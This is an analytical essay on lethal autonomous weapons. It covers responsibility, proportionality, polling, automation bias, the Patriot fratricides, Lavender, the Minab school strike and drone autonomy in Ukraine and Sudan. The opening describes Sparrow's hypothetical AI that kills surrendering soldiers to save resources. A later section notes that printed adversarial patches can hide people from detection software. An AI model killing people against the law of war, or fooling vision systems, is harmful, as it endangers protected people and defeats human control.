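In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned; it knows that the soldiers want to surrender and decides to kill them, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should be tried when an AI does it.

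Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then considers who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they can't foresee all its choices if it learns from experience. The commander gave an order, but the order did not determine what the machine did. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

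Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. He granted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. His argument applies to machines that form and revise their own aims, not to a munition that dives at radar signals.

Most defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander answers for the decision to deploy them. An officer who releases a poorly tested drone beside a market has acted recklessly, whatever the drone then does. Sparrow anticipated this reply. He argued that if a "smart" weapon's autonomy is just unpredictability, then more autonomy should make armies trust it less, which is the opposite of what its makers promise. But if the weapon really does choose, he argued, it is unfair to blame the officer for its choice.

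In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard rejects the idea of a machine that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. He argues that either the weapon carries out decisions that people built into it, and those people share the responsibility, or it is a genuine agent and is responsible itself.

Sparrow's best evidence is a comparison with child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control but are too young to blame. But the law can still punish the adults who send them to fight. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of enlisting children and using them in combat. The judges did not have to decide who was to blame for each thing the children did, because sending them to fight was itself the crime. A treaty could likewise make it a crime to deploy certain weapons, so the comparison supports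 a ban more than it shows that nobody could ever be held responsible.

Without such a treaty, the law on commanders fits these weapons badly. Heyns notes that commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to act, but he doubts that many will understand a weapon's programming well enough to be liable under that test. The remedies he lists include naming the responsible person before each mission, recording every lethal strike and reviewing the footage, and dividing responsibility among several people. With these measures, someone would always have to account for a strike, as a ship's captain must account for a grounding that happened while he slept, but that person would not always deserve punishment. A careful officer whose well-tested drone kills a family has probably committed no crime, and the same is true of an officer whose soldiers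 make an honest mistake at a checkpoint.

Sparrow thought human approval of each strike would avoid his dilemma for a time. He expected armies to stop requiring it eventually, because combat was getting faster and enemies would attack the communication links. The value of human approval also depends on how people respond to machine recommendations.

### Can a machine weigh civilian lives?

To apply the rule of proportionality, a program would need to estimate the expected harm to civilians and the expected military advantage, and to know how much harm a given advantage can justify. It could then refuse any attack expected to do more harm than that. Engineers can make some progress on estimating harm by counting the people nearby and modelling the blast. But the military advantage keeps changing, since a bridge may be worth a great deal on the morning of an offensive and nothing by the evening,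 and no treaty sets the amount of harm that a given advantage can justify.

Heyns makes the same point without algebra, and adds that lawyers interpret the rule with phrases like "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander". Asaro goes further and argues that the law imposes a duty to consider the lives at stake, rather than to calculate the right answer. In his view, a program that always gave the correct answer would still not fulfill that duty.

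Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules. Modern AI weakens that argument a little, because a system can learn from examples without anyone writing the rules down. But somebody still has to label the examples, and experienced military lawyers disagree about which attacks were proportionate, so the system would learn the opinions of whoever did the labelling.

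A more practical reply is that the commander can judge proportionality before launch and set simple limits based on that judgment. For example, the drone may attack only rocket launchers, only until noon, and only if it detects nobody within 200 metres. Heyns reports that some experts favour this division of labour, at least at first. It works well in a desert but less well in a town, where people come and go. A ceasefire at ten o'clock would also remove the military reason for destroying the launchers, yet the drone could keep attacking them until noon. The argument therefore supports requiring a human judgment recent enough, and limits tight enough, to remain valid when the weapon strikes, but not a separate judgment about every launcher.

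### The soldier in the comparison

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into armed robots, which would block any attack that broke the rules of war. He bases his case largely on how soldiers behave. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging property.

Heyns concedes much of this. Robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, and they do not rape. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to stay alive, but a robot can approach and wait until someone fires at it. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics compare autonomous weapons with a human who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on the result, and that such a human hardly exists. Decades of psychological research show that fear and bias badly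 distort decisions in combat.

Heller's criticism is fair, but it doesn't follow that the machine should decide. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent is out of danger too, and software that can pick out civilians could, as Asaro suggests, warn a human instead of replacing him. Renic and Schwarz also accuse the optimists of idealising robots, since the humane robot in these arguments is an abstraction. Robots also lack the emotions that make soldiers refuse orders. An army that orders a massacre has to find people willing to carry it out, whereas robots, as Heyns notes, do not question their commanders.

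### Five deaths or ten

Suppose that an army has to drive enemy fighters out of a town where 10,000 civilians live. Human soldiers would mistake ten civilians for fighters and kill them. Machines would make the same mistake with five. Either force would take the town equally quickly, and nobody can tell beforehand who the victims will be. (Whether real weapons are this good is a separate question.)

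On the strict dignity view, the army must send the soldiers, even though five more residents would die. This is hard to accept, because any one resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by the soldiers and a 1 in 2,000 chance of being killed by the machines. She has good reason to prefer the machines, and it seems odd to double her risk out of respect for her. Defenders can answer that respecting people is not the same as giving them the better odds, and that the fighters in the town have dignity too. Or they can treat dignity as one important consideration among others. The army might then refuse the machines if they would kill nine residents where soldiers would kill ten, but accept them if they would kill one where soldiers would kill a thousand. This is more plausible, but it means that enough accuracy could outweigh the objection, which Heyns denied.

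The implications of Sparrow's argument depend on how the civilians die. If angry soldiers murdered some of the ten, prosecutors could charge them. If all ten deaths were honest mistakes, probably nobody would be guilty, whether the army used soldiers or machines. It also matters whether the army knows the machines' error rate. A commander who expects about five wrongful deaths has accepted that risk, much as an artillery officer does, and Sparrow thinks it fair to hold the artillery officer responsible. His objection would be far stronger if the machines killed five people they had identified as surrendering.

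The duty to take precautions may even favour the machines here. Heyns mentions the argument that an army could be obliged to use its robots if they obey the law better than its soldiers do. Proportionality is a separate test. Whichever force goes in, somebody has to judge whether the town is worth the civilian lives that may be lost, and the figures of five and ten aren't enough to decide that.

The example leaves out a third possibility. If machines found the targets and humans made the decisions, the army might wrongly kill only three people, and nobody would need to choose between dignity and lives. That choice arises only if there is no time or no radio link for a human decision. The example also counts only one operation. Heyns warned that even if each war killed fewer people, wars could kill more people in total, because governments would find them easier to start. Three operations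 with machines would kill fifteen civilians, five more than one operation with soldiers.

If the machines improved until they almost never hit the wrong person, the complaint that they cannot tell a farmer from a fighter would disappear. So would much of the doubt about whether they can estimate harm, although people would still have to decide how much harm a military gain is worth. Sparrow's problem would arise less often but would not go away. The dignity objection would be just as strong, because it does not depend on errors.

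### Each target or each attack?

Only the strict dignity argument supports requiring a human decision about every person a weapon attacks, and by that argument much artillery fire is wrong too. Asaro demands a considered human decision in each use of force, which might allow one decision to cover several deaths if the person making it had those lives in mind. The arguments from responsibility and proportionality support a weaker requirement, that someone understands the weapon, judges what the attack is worth and sets limits that will hold until it ends. An officer could do all that at the start of a short attack in a small area, but not for a week-long hunt across a province.

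None of these arguments gives much reason to make a sailor approve each shot at an incoming missile, since nobody is aboard it. They apply most strongly to weapons that search for people, which is where the Red Cross would draw the line. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (August 2026) reported a joint statement by the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president that called autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". The line is not perfectly consistent, because it doesn't protect tank crews. The best defense of it is that a commander who sends a drone after tanks knows there are people inside.

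### What people tell pollsters

The Martens Clause gives public opinion some legal weight because it refers to the public conscience. Pollsters surveyed Americans on the subject several times in early 2026, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons.

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 American adults on February 25 for a technology think tank. It found that 79% thought a human should "always make the final decision" before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them. Many respondents were new to the subject, as 56% had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute.

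Ten days later the same firm polled 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" instead of being left entirely to AI. The two polls found similar percentages but asked about different standards. A commander who thinks hard before releasing a swarm might meet the second standard, but would fail the first if the swarm then chose whom to kill. The full results (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) also show 66% in favour of military safeguards against AI tools for "domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons". Because that question combined two issues, the result doesn't show which one people had in mind.

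Abroad, the results depend heavily on the wording. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found that 61% of 20,505 adults in 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% favoured it. Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* describes an earlier Ipsos poll in which 66% of opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line and 54% said they would be unaccountable. In that poll, 52% of Americans were opposed.

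*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a milder answer from a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States and China. The survey asked how appropriate it was for an AI-controlled defence system to detect and destroy "enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". In every country, respondents rated this the least appropriate of six military uses of AI, but the average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. A defence system that destroys "units" sounds less alarming than a lethal weapon, and some respondents may have pictured tanks rather than people.

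Experiments suggest that many people would change their minds about autonomous weapons if the facts changed. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that moral conviction was common among Americans but that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

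Neither result shows how people would choose between five deaths and ten. In May, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, to measure how much better autonomous weapons would have to be before people supported them. In the meantime, Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked Americans a fairly similar question about medicine, which was who should read their scans if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both, which is impossible with a drone out of radio contact.

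## Does human approval give a person real control?

Most people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted a human and a machine to read their medical scans together. Armies that use AI to find targets usually promise a similar arrangement, with software proposing a target and a person approving it. This protects civilians only if the person catches some of the software's mistakes. Both the American pledge of human judgment and the demand for meaningful human control rest on the assumption that people can do this.

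### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, as when an officer approves a farmhouse as a target just because software listed it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is ignoring good advice, such as a correct warning that a building is a school, because it came from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both mistakes in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practised on five pictures, with feedback, and then judged ten more in which some or all of the aircraft's features were hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right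 or wrong at random, and could keep their answer or switch.

Participants switched 23% of the time. Those with a moderate familiarity with AI deferred to it most, with an estimated 29% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Participants who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice only 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. People also deferred to human advisers, and when the adviser was said to have "extensive testing and training", they switched more often for a human than for an AI.

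These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than tossing a coin, so taking advice was often sensible. The experiment may understate the problem for armies, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an officer who approves targets usually sees the machine's answer first. But the participants were also civilians with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but that seems doubtful for a crew that has trained on one system for months.

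A 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured mistakes directly. They gave people a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed problems that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when it was contradicted by other instruments, which they had been told were fully accurate.

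### Two friendly planes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American batteries of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly planes and killed three airmen.

On March 22 a British Tornado jet flew towards a Patriot battery. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, but US Central Command later concluded that the Tornado's was faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. The battery's software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew saw what looked like a missile heading towards them.

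The crew had little other information. Radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have warned the battery not to fire, but MIT Technology Review explains that the Patriots had little or no contact with them. A British military inquiry found in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry added that Patriot crews trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

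Less than two weeks later, the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and another Patriot killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes for the Patriot batteries' shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as it already had in exercises, and the batteries had too little information about what else was in the sky. The batteries also ran largely automatically, and "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. CNAS (2017) also blamed a complex mix of human and machine failures.

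The Patriots fired at eleven objects, of which nine were missiles and two were friendly planes. Those two planes were among 41,000 flights, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which might look excellent in a test report. When real targets are rare, even a small error rate can make an alarm untrustworthy, and the crews had learned to treat alarms as reliable.

The automation also did a lot of good, since none of the nine missiles caused any damage. People made mistakes without it too. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy missile site. Still, the board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. An extra approval step would not have helped the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had already decided to fire. Central Command found that this crew had followed its procedures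 and rules of engagement.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The Patriot crew had to judge one object in about a minute. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly had to judge thousands of people.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, reports on a program that the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 of them at one point. The officers said the military knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, and called the human role a "rubber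 stamp".

The Israeli military replied that the data was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover pointed out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims.

A New York Times investigation from December 2024 supports the general picture. It found that the Israeli military had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and then turned to AI on a vast scale to find more. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack of October 2023. But the 20-second and 10% figures still come only from Abraham's sources. Both sides agree that software proposed people as targets and officers approved them, but they dispute how carefully the officers checked. Utrecht University describes Lavender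 as a decision-support system, so the main treaty proposals would not cover it.

Suppose the officers' figures are right, and 10% of the names on the list were wrong:

- A list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 people who should not have been on it.
- If reviewers caught half of these mistakes, 1,850 would remain.
- If engineers cut the error rate to 1%, the list would still contain 370 wrong names before any review.

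These are not estimates of deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and strikes also killed relatives and neighbours who were not on it. If nearly everyone on the list was male, checking that the target is a man would remove very few of the wrong names.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer would need about 206 hours to approve all 37,000, and ten officers could finish in less than three working days. At ten minutes per name, ten officers would need 77 working days. A serious review would therefore require many more reviewers or lose much of the speed that makes such software attractive.

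### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and American commanders have openly described using AI in the war. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that senior officials said the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that more than 100,000 Pentagon personnel were using Maven by September.

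O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the campaign and 13,000 in the first month. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, although many teams worked at the same time and had presumably prepared some targets before the war. Nobody has published an error rate for these strikes, but even a 1% rate would mean 130 wrong targets in the first month.

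One was a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit it on February 28 and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts range from 156 to at least 175. President Trump said that Iran had struck the school, but two officials told The Intercept (2026) that the US military's preliminary inquiry had found that the United States struck it through a "targeting error". The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

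The role of AI is much less certain, because most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials and second-hand reports. Several accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date:

- Military records still labelled the school as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to Bloomberg's sources, whose account appears in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
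- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people choosing targets missed the note, and the military's systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", three sources told CNN, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own targeting platform.

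Bloomberg's sources went further and blamed the way people used Maven. They said that the system recommended the site and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

Other officials dispute that AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guard complex in Minab was a fixed site it already knew about. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault, and that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human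 had made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A human could have made the final decision and still relied on the same outdated record as the software. In that case the approval added almost nothing as a check, and it would hardly matter whether the site came from Maven or an old list. An independent source might have helped, and one was easy to find. Semafor notes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

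Steven Feldstein, a former senior State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence for each target. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, thinks that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school in Minab. Four months later, the administration had neither accepted blame nor released its findings.

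Earlier evidence about Maven is also discouraging. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose after the software arrived and saw no evidence that AI had reduced it. The software may not have caused the increase, since commanders may have changed how often they attacked, and under what rules, during the same period.

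### What makes approval more than a formality?

An officer needs enough time to check a target, but time is of little use without information from a source other than the machine. The Patriot crew had more time than the officer in Gaza reportedly took, but still had no good way to discover the mistake. To check a building, an officer might need a recent image of it and the date of the record that lists it as a military site.

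Training should teach people how the system fails and what a false alarm looks like. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could be harmful if it makes people confident without teaching them to spot errors. Officers also need the authority to refuse a target without hurting their careers. Their workload must leave them time to examine a target closely enough to refuse it, because someone who has to clear 300 targets before dawn will find it hard to spend an hour on one.

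An army could check whether the officers who approve its software's recommendations are catching errors. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and officers reject only two of 1,000 recommendations, they are missing nearly all its mistakes. Commanders could also add known errors to the recommendations and count how many the officers catch.

Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the Geneva draft of December 2025 requires all of these conditions:

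| Condition | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | No minimum for approving a target |
| Information | Controls that operators can understand | Recommends controls that operators can understand |
| Training | Required | Recommended, with measures against automation bias |
| Authority to refuse | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Workload | No limit on approvals | Suggests limiting the number of attacks, but not approvals |

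The law of war's duty to take feasible precautions would include checking a doubtful target, but it sets no minimum time for an officer to spend on the check. The Pentagon's wider AI principles also apply to programs like Maven, though the office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

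Roff and Moyes come closer to describing real control, because they require that a person have accurate information and a chance to act in time. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would apply that standard only to weapons that select targets without a person. An army could add a 20-second human approval to such a weapon, then argue that a person now selects the targets and the treaty no longer applies. In the United States, the same change could make the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. Negotiators could discourage this by counting approval as human selection only if the person has the time and information to reject the target.

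## Do autonomous weapons spare civilians or endanger them?

If a person's approval sometimes adds little, it matters a great deal whether the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person would. In a November 2026 working paper quoted by Edwards, the United States argues that existing practice already shows how autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". Human Rights Watch and other critics expect autonomous weapons to increase those risks.

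### What would settle it

The best evidence would be error rates for similar attacks with and without autonomy. Suppose some crews hunt enemy trucks with piloted drones while others release drones that find trucks by themselves. Both groups work in the same district, with civilian traffic on the roads and an enemy who jams radios and puts out decoys. Independent investigators then work out what each drone hit. They would have to count the military trucks destroyed as well as the mistakes, because drones could make few mistakes simply by hitting very little.

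No army appears to have published a comparison of how often piloted and autonomous drones hit the wrong target under similar conditions. Ordinary combat records could mislead because crews probably rely on autonomy most where jamming is worst. If piloted drones hit the wrong target in 1% of attacks and autonomous ones in 0.5%, researchers would also need about 4,700 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

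The public evidence consists mostly of hit rates from officials and manufacturers, examinations of wreckage, and claims by governments at war.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

The most common form of autonomy on the battlefield is terminal guidance, in which a pilot picks the target and software flies the last stretch. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian module called Underdog, which can guide a drone into a target up to 2,000 metres away. Its maker had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025.

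Autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The improvement may be smaller for good crews. The Christian Science Monitor cites a Ukrainian official who put the hit rate of most piloted drones at 30–50% in 2024, and as low as 10% for new pilots. The maker of the Bumblebee, a semi-autonomous drone, claims more than 70% direct hits, but DroneXL (2026) traces that figure to a sales pamphlet. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. CSIS's figures and the technicians' account could both be true if the software outperforms an average pilot whose signal keeps failing, but not an expert with a clear picture.

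None of these figures measures whether the drones spare civilians. A hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the target its pilot chose, whether or not the pilot chose correctly. Suppose pilots mistakenly choose a civilian vehicle in 2 of every 100 attacks. At a hit rate of 15%, 100 launches would destroy 15 vehicles on average, 0.3 of them civilian. At 75%, they would destroy 75, 1.5 of them civilian. Civilian losses per launch would rise fivefold, but losses per military vehicle destroyed would stay the same.

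Terminal guidance could still help bystanders by reducing the number of jammed drones that crash in unintended places. CSIS found that crews with autonomous navigation often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But it also noted that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than at an exact point, which could endanger civilians on a busy street.

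The Russian Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of foam and plywood, has a cruder version of this guidance. Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the drone's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without classifying it. If the software switched from tracking an army truck to tracking a passing car, the drone could not recognise the mistake.

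The best support for the American claim comes from air defence. Varenikova (2026) reported that Ukrainian interceptor drones made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026. Russia launches these long-range drones at Ukrainian cities, so shooting one down may well save civilians, although nobody has published an estimate of how many. A machine that attacks other machines in the air also avoids the hardest problem, telling civilians from combatants.

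### Drones that choose their own targets

The Libyan case is well known, but the evidence is ambiguous. A United Nations panel of experts (2021) reported that during the fighting of 2020, remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces. The word "or" leaves open which weapon struck whom. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which describes their settings rather than any particular strike.

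The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, though The Verge, in an article that the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, took it to mean losses among the retreating forces. There is no known hit rate for the Kargu-2 and no count of civilian deaths.

The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that in 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode". Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. Even if Kokhanovskyy is right, the test is little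 evidence of whether the drones can tell civilians from soldiers, because a weapon that kills everything may still spare civilians if its users send it to a stretch of front where none remain.

There is more physical evidence on Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous. V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used to control them, but those from October and November had no communication equipment. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat and keeps developing it despite civilian casualties.

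She also relays a report that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. This would be a disturbing example of machines selecting a crowd as a target, but a person may have been involved. The attack predates the versions without modems, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that a pilot can also fly the V2U by video.

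The clearest report of civilian deaths comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where Russian drones attacked a gas station on July 6, 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage and found video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Gizmodo suggests that these may be the first reported civilian deaths of the war from a completely AI-driven system.

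The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering, but they don't show what the drone was meant to target. Its software may have mistaken the gas station for a military site, which would be a technical error. Or it may have worked as intended and struck the kind of place its users wanted to hit.

### Sudan, and the human alternative

Drones killed at least 880 civilians in Sudan's war in the first four months of 2026, more than 80% of all civilian deaths, according to UN News' *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026). By May 11 the UN's count had passed 1,000, the Sudan Tribune (2026) reports. The monitoring group ACLED found that drone attacks rose by 81% in 2025 while deaths from them, including combatants, rose by 600%, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The average attack therefore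 killed almost four times as many people as the year before.

These figures cover drones in general. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute, blames "algorithmic targeting" for civilian deaths in Sudanese hospitals and schools. But The Reckoning Project (2026), which documented 17 air and drone strikes in Darfur, found evidence that the warring parties attacked civilians deliberately or failed to distinguish them from military targets. Armies can do either with piloted drones, so Sudan is poor evidence about autonomy. Gaza and Iran are also weak evidence, because the AI that journalists described there mostly proposed targets for people to approve.

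Sudan does show that a human decision does not guarantee restraint, and the war in Ukraine shows it even more plainly. Russian drone pilots who can see their targets on video have hit obviously civilian ones so often that people call the practice a "human safari", according to the Institute for the Study of War. A UN inquiry found that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Ukrainian forces have a similar number of drones but attack civilians much less, which suggests that orders and discipline matter more here than technology.

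Autonomy might reduce honest mistakes, but it would not restrain an army that wants to kill civilians, and it could make such an army harder to prosecute. Euromaidan Press' *Russian operator saw funeral procession in Sumy on his screen* (2026) reports that a Russian operator steered a drone into a funeral procession in Sumy that was visible on his screen. Ukrainian prosecutors opened 6,771 criminal proceedings over drone attacks in 2025, up from 2,427 in 2024. If a drone has no radio link, nobody sees the victims before it strikes, and an investigator may have to infer intent from its software.

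### How the machines go wrong

A recognition program learns from labelled pictures and becomes less reliable when the battlefield stops resembling them. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images so that the software fits on cheap chips. CSIS found that the models need constant retraining as the enemy adapts, and that bad weather, camouflage and fast targets still cause trouble. Bad weather caused similar trouble for Maven.

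Demonstrations can hide this problem. When the makers of Underdog showed their software to The New York Times in the summer of 2025, a drone chased a black SUV for half an hour and the driver couldn't shake it off. But the SUV was slow and alone, in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way, and the software didn't have to determine whether it was a military vehicle.

That decision is often the hardest part. Calibre Defence thinks software can readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers because little else looks like them. But soldiers on both sides in Ukraine travel to the front in civilian vehicles. A drone that has not seen uniformed soldiers get into a van would struggle to tell it from a plumber's. Better cameras wouldn't help much, since the two vans may look identical.

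Enemies can also deceive the software. CSIS reports that AI can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but software can also be fooled by things that wouldn't fool a person. In 2019 the Belgian researchers Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé showed that a person could hide from YOLOv2, a widely used detection program, by carrying a printed patch. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a later program in the same family, though the old patch might not work on it. If such tricks do work in war, fighters will be the first to learn them, and civilians who don't know them will still be detected.

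Bias is another source of error when the target is a person. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Those programs are old, and a weapon would look for other things, such as a rifle or a way of moving, but it could have the same fault. For example, a drone trained mostly on pictures of able-bodied soldiers and civilians might mistake a crutch for a weapon.

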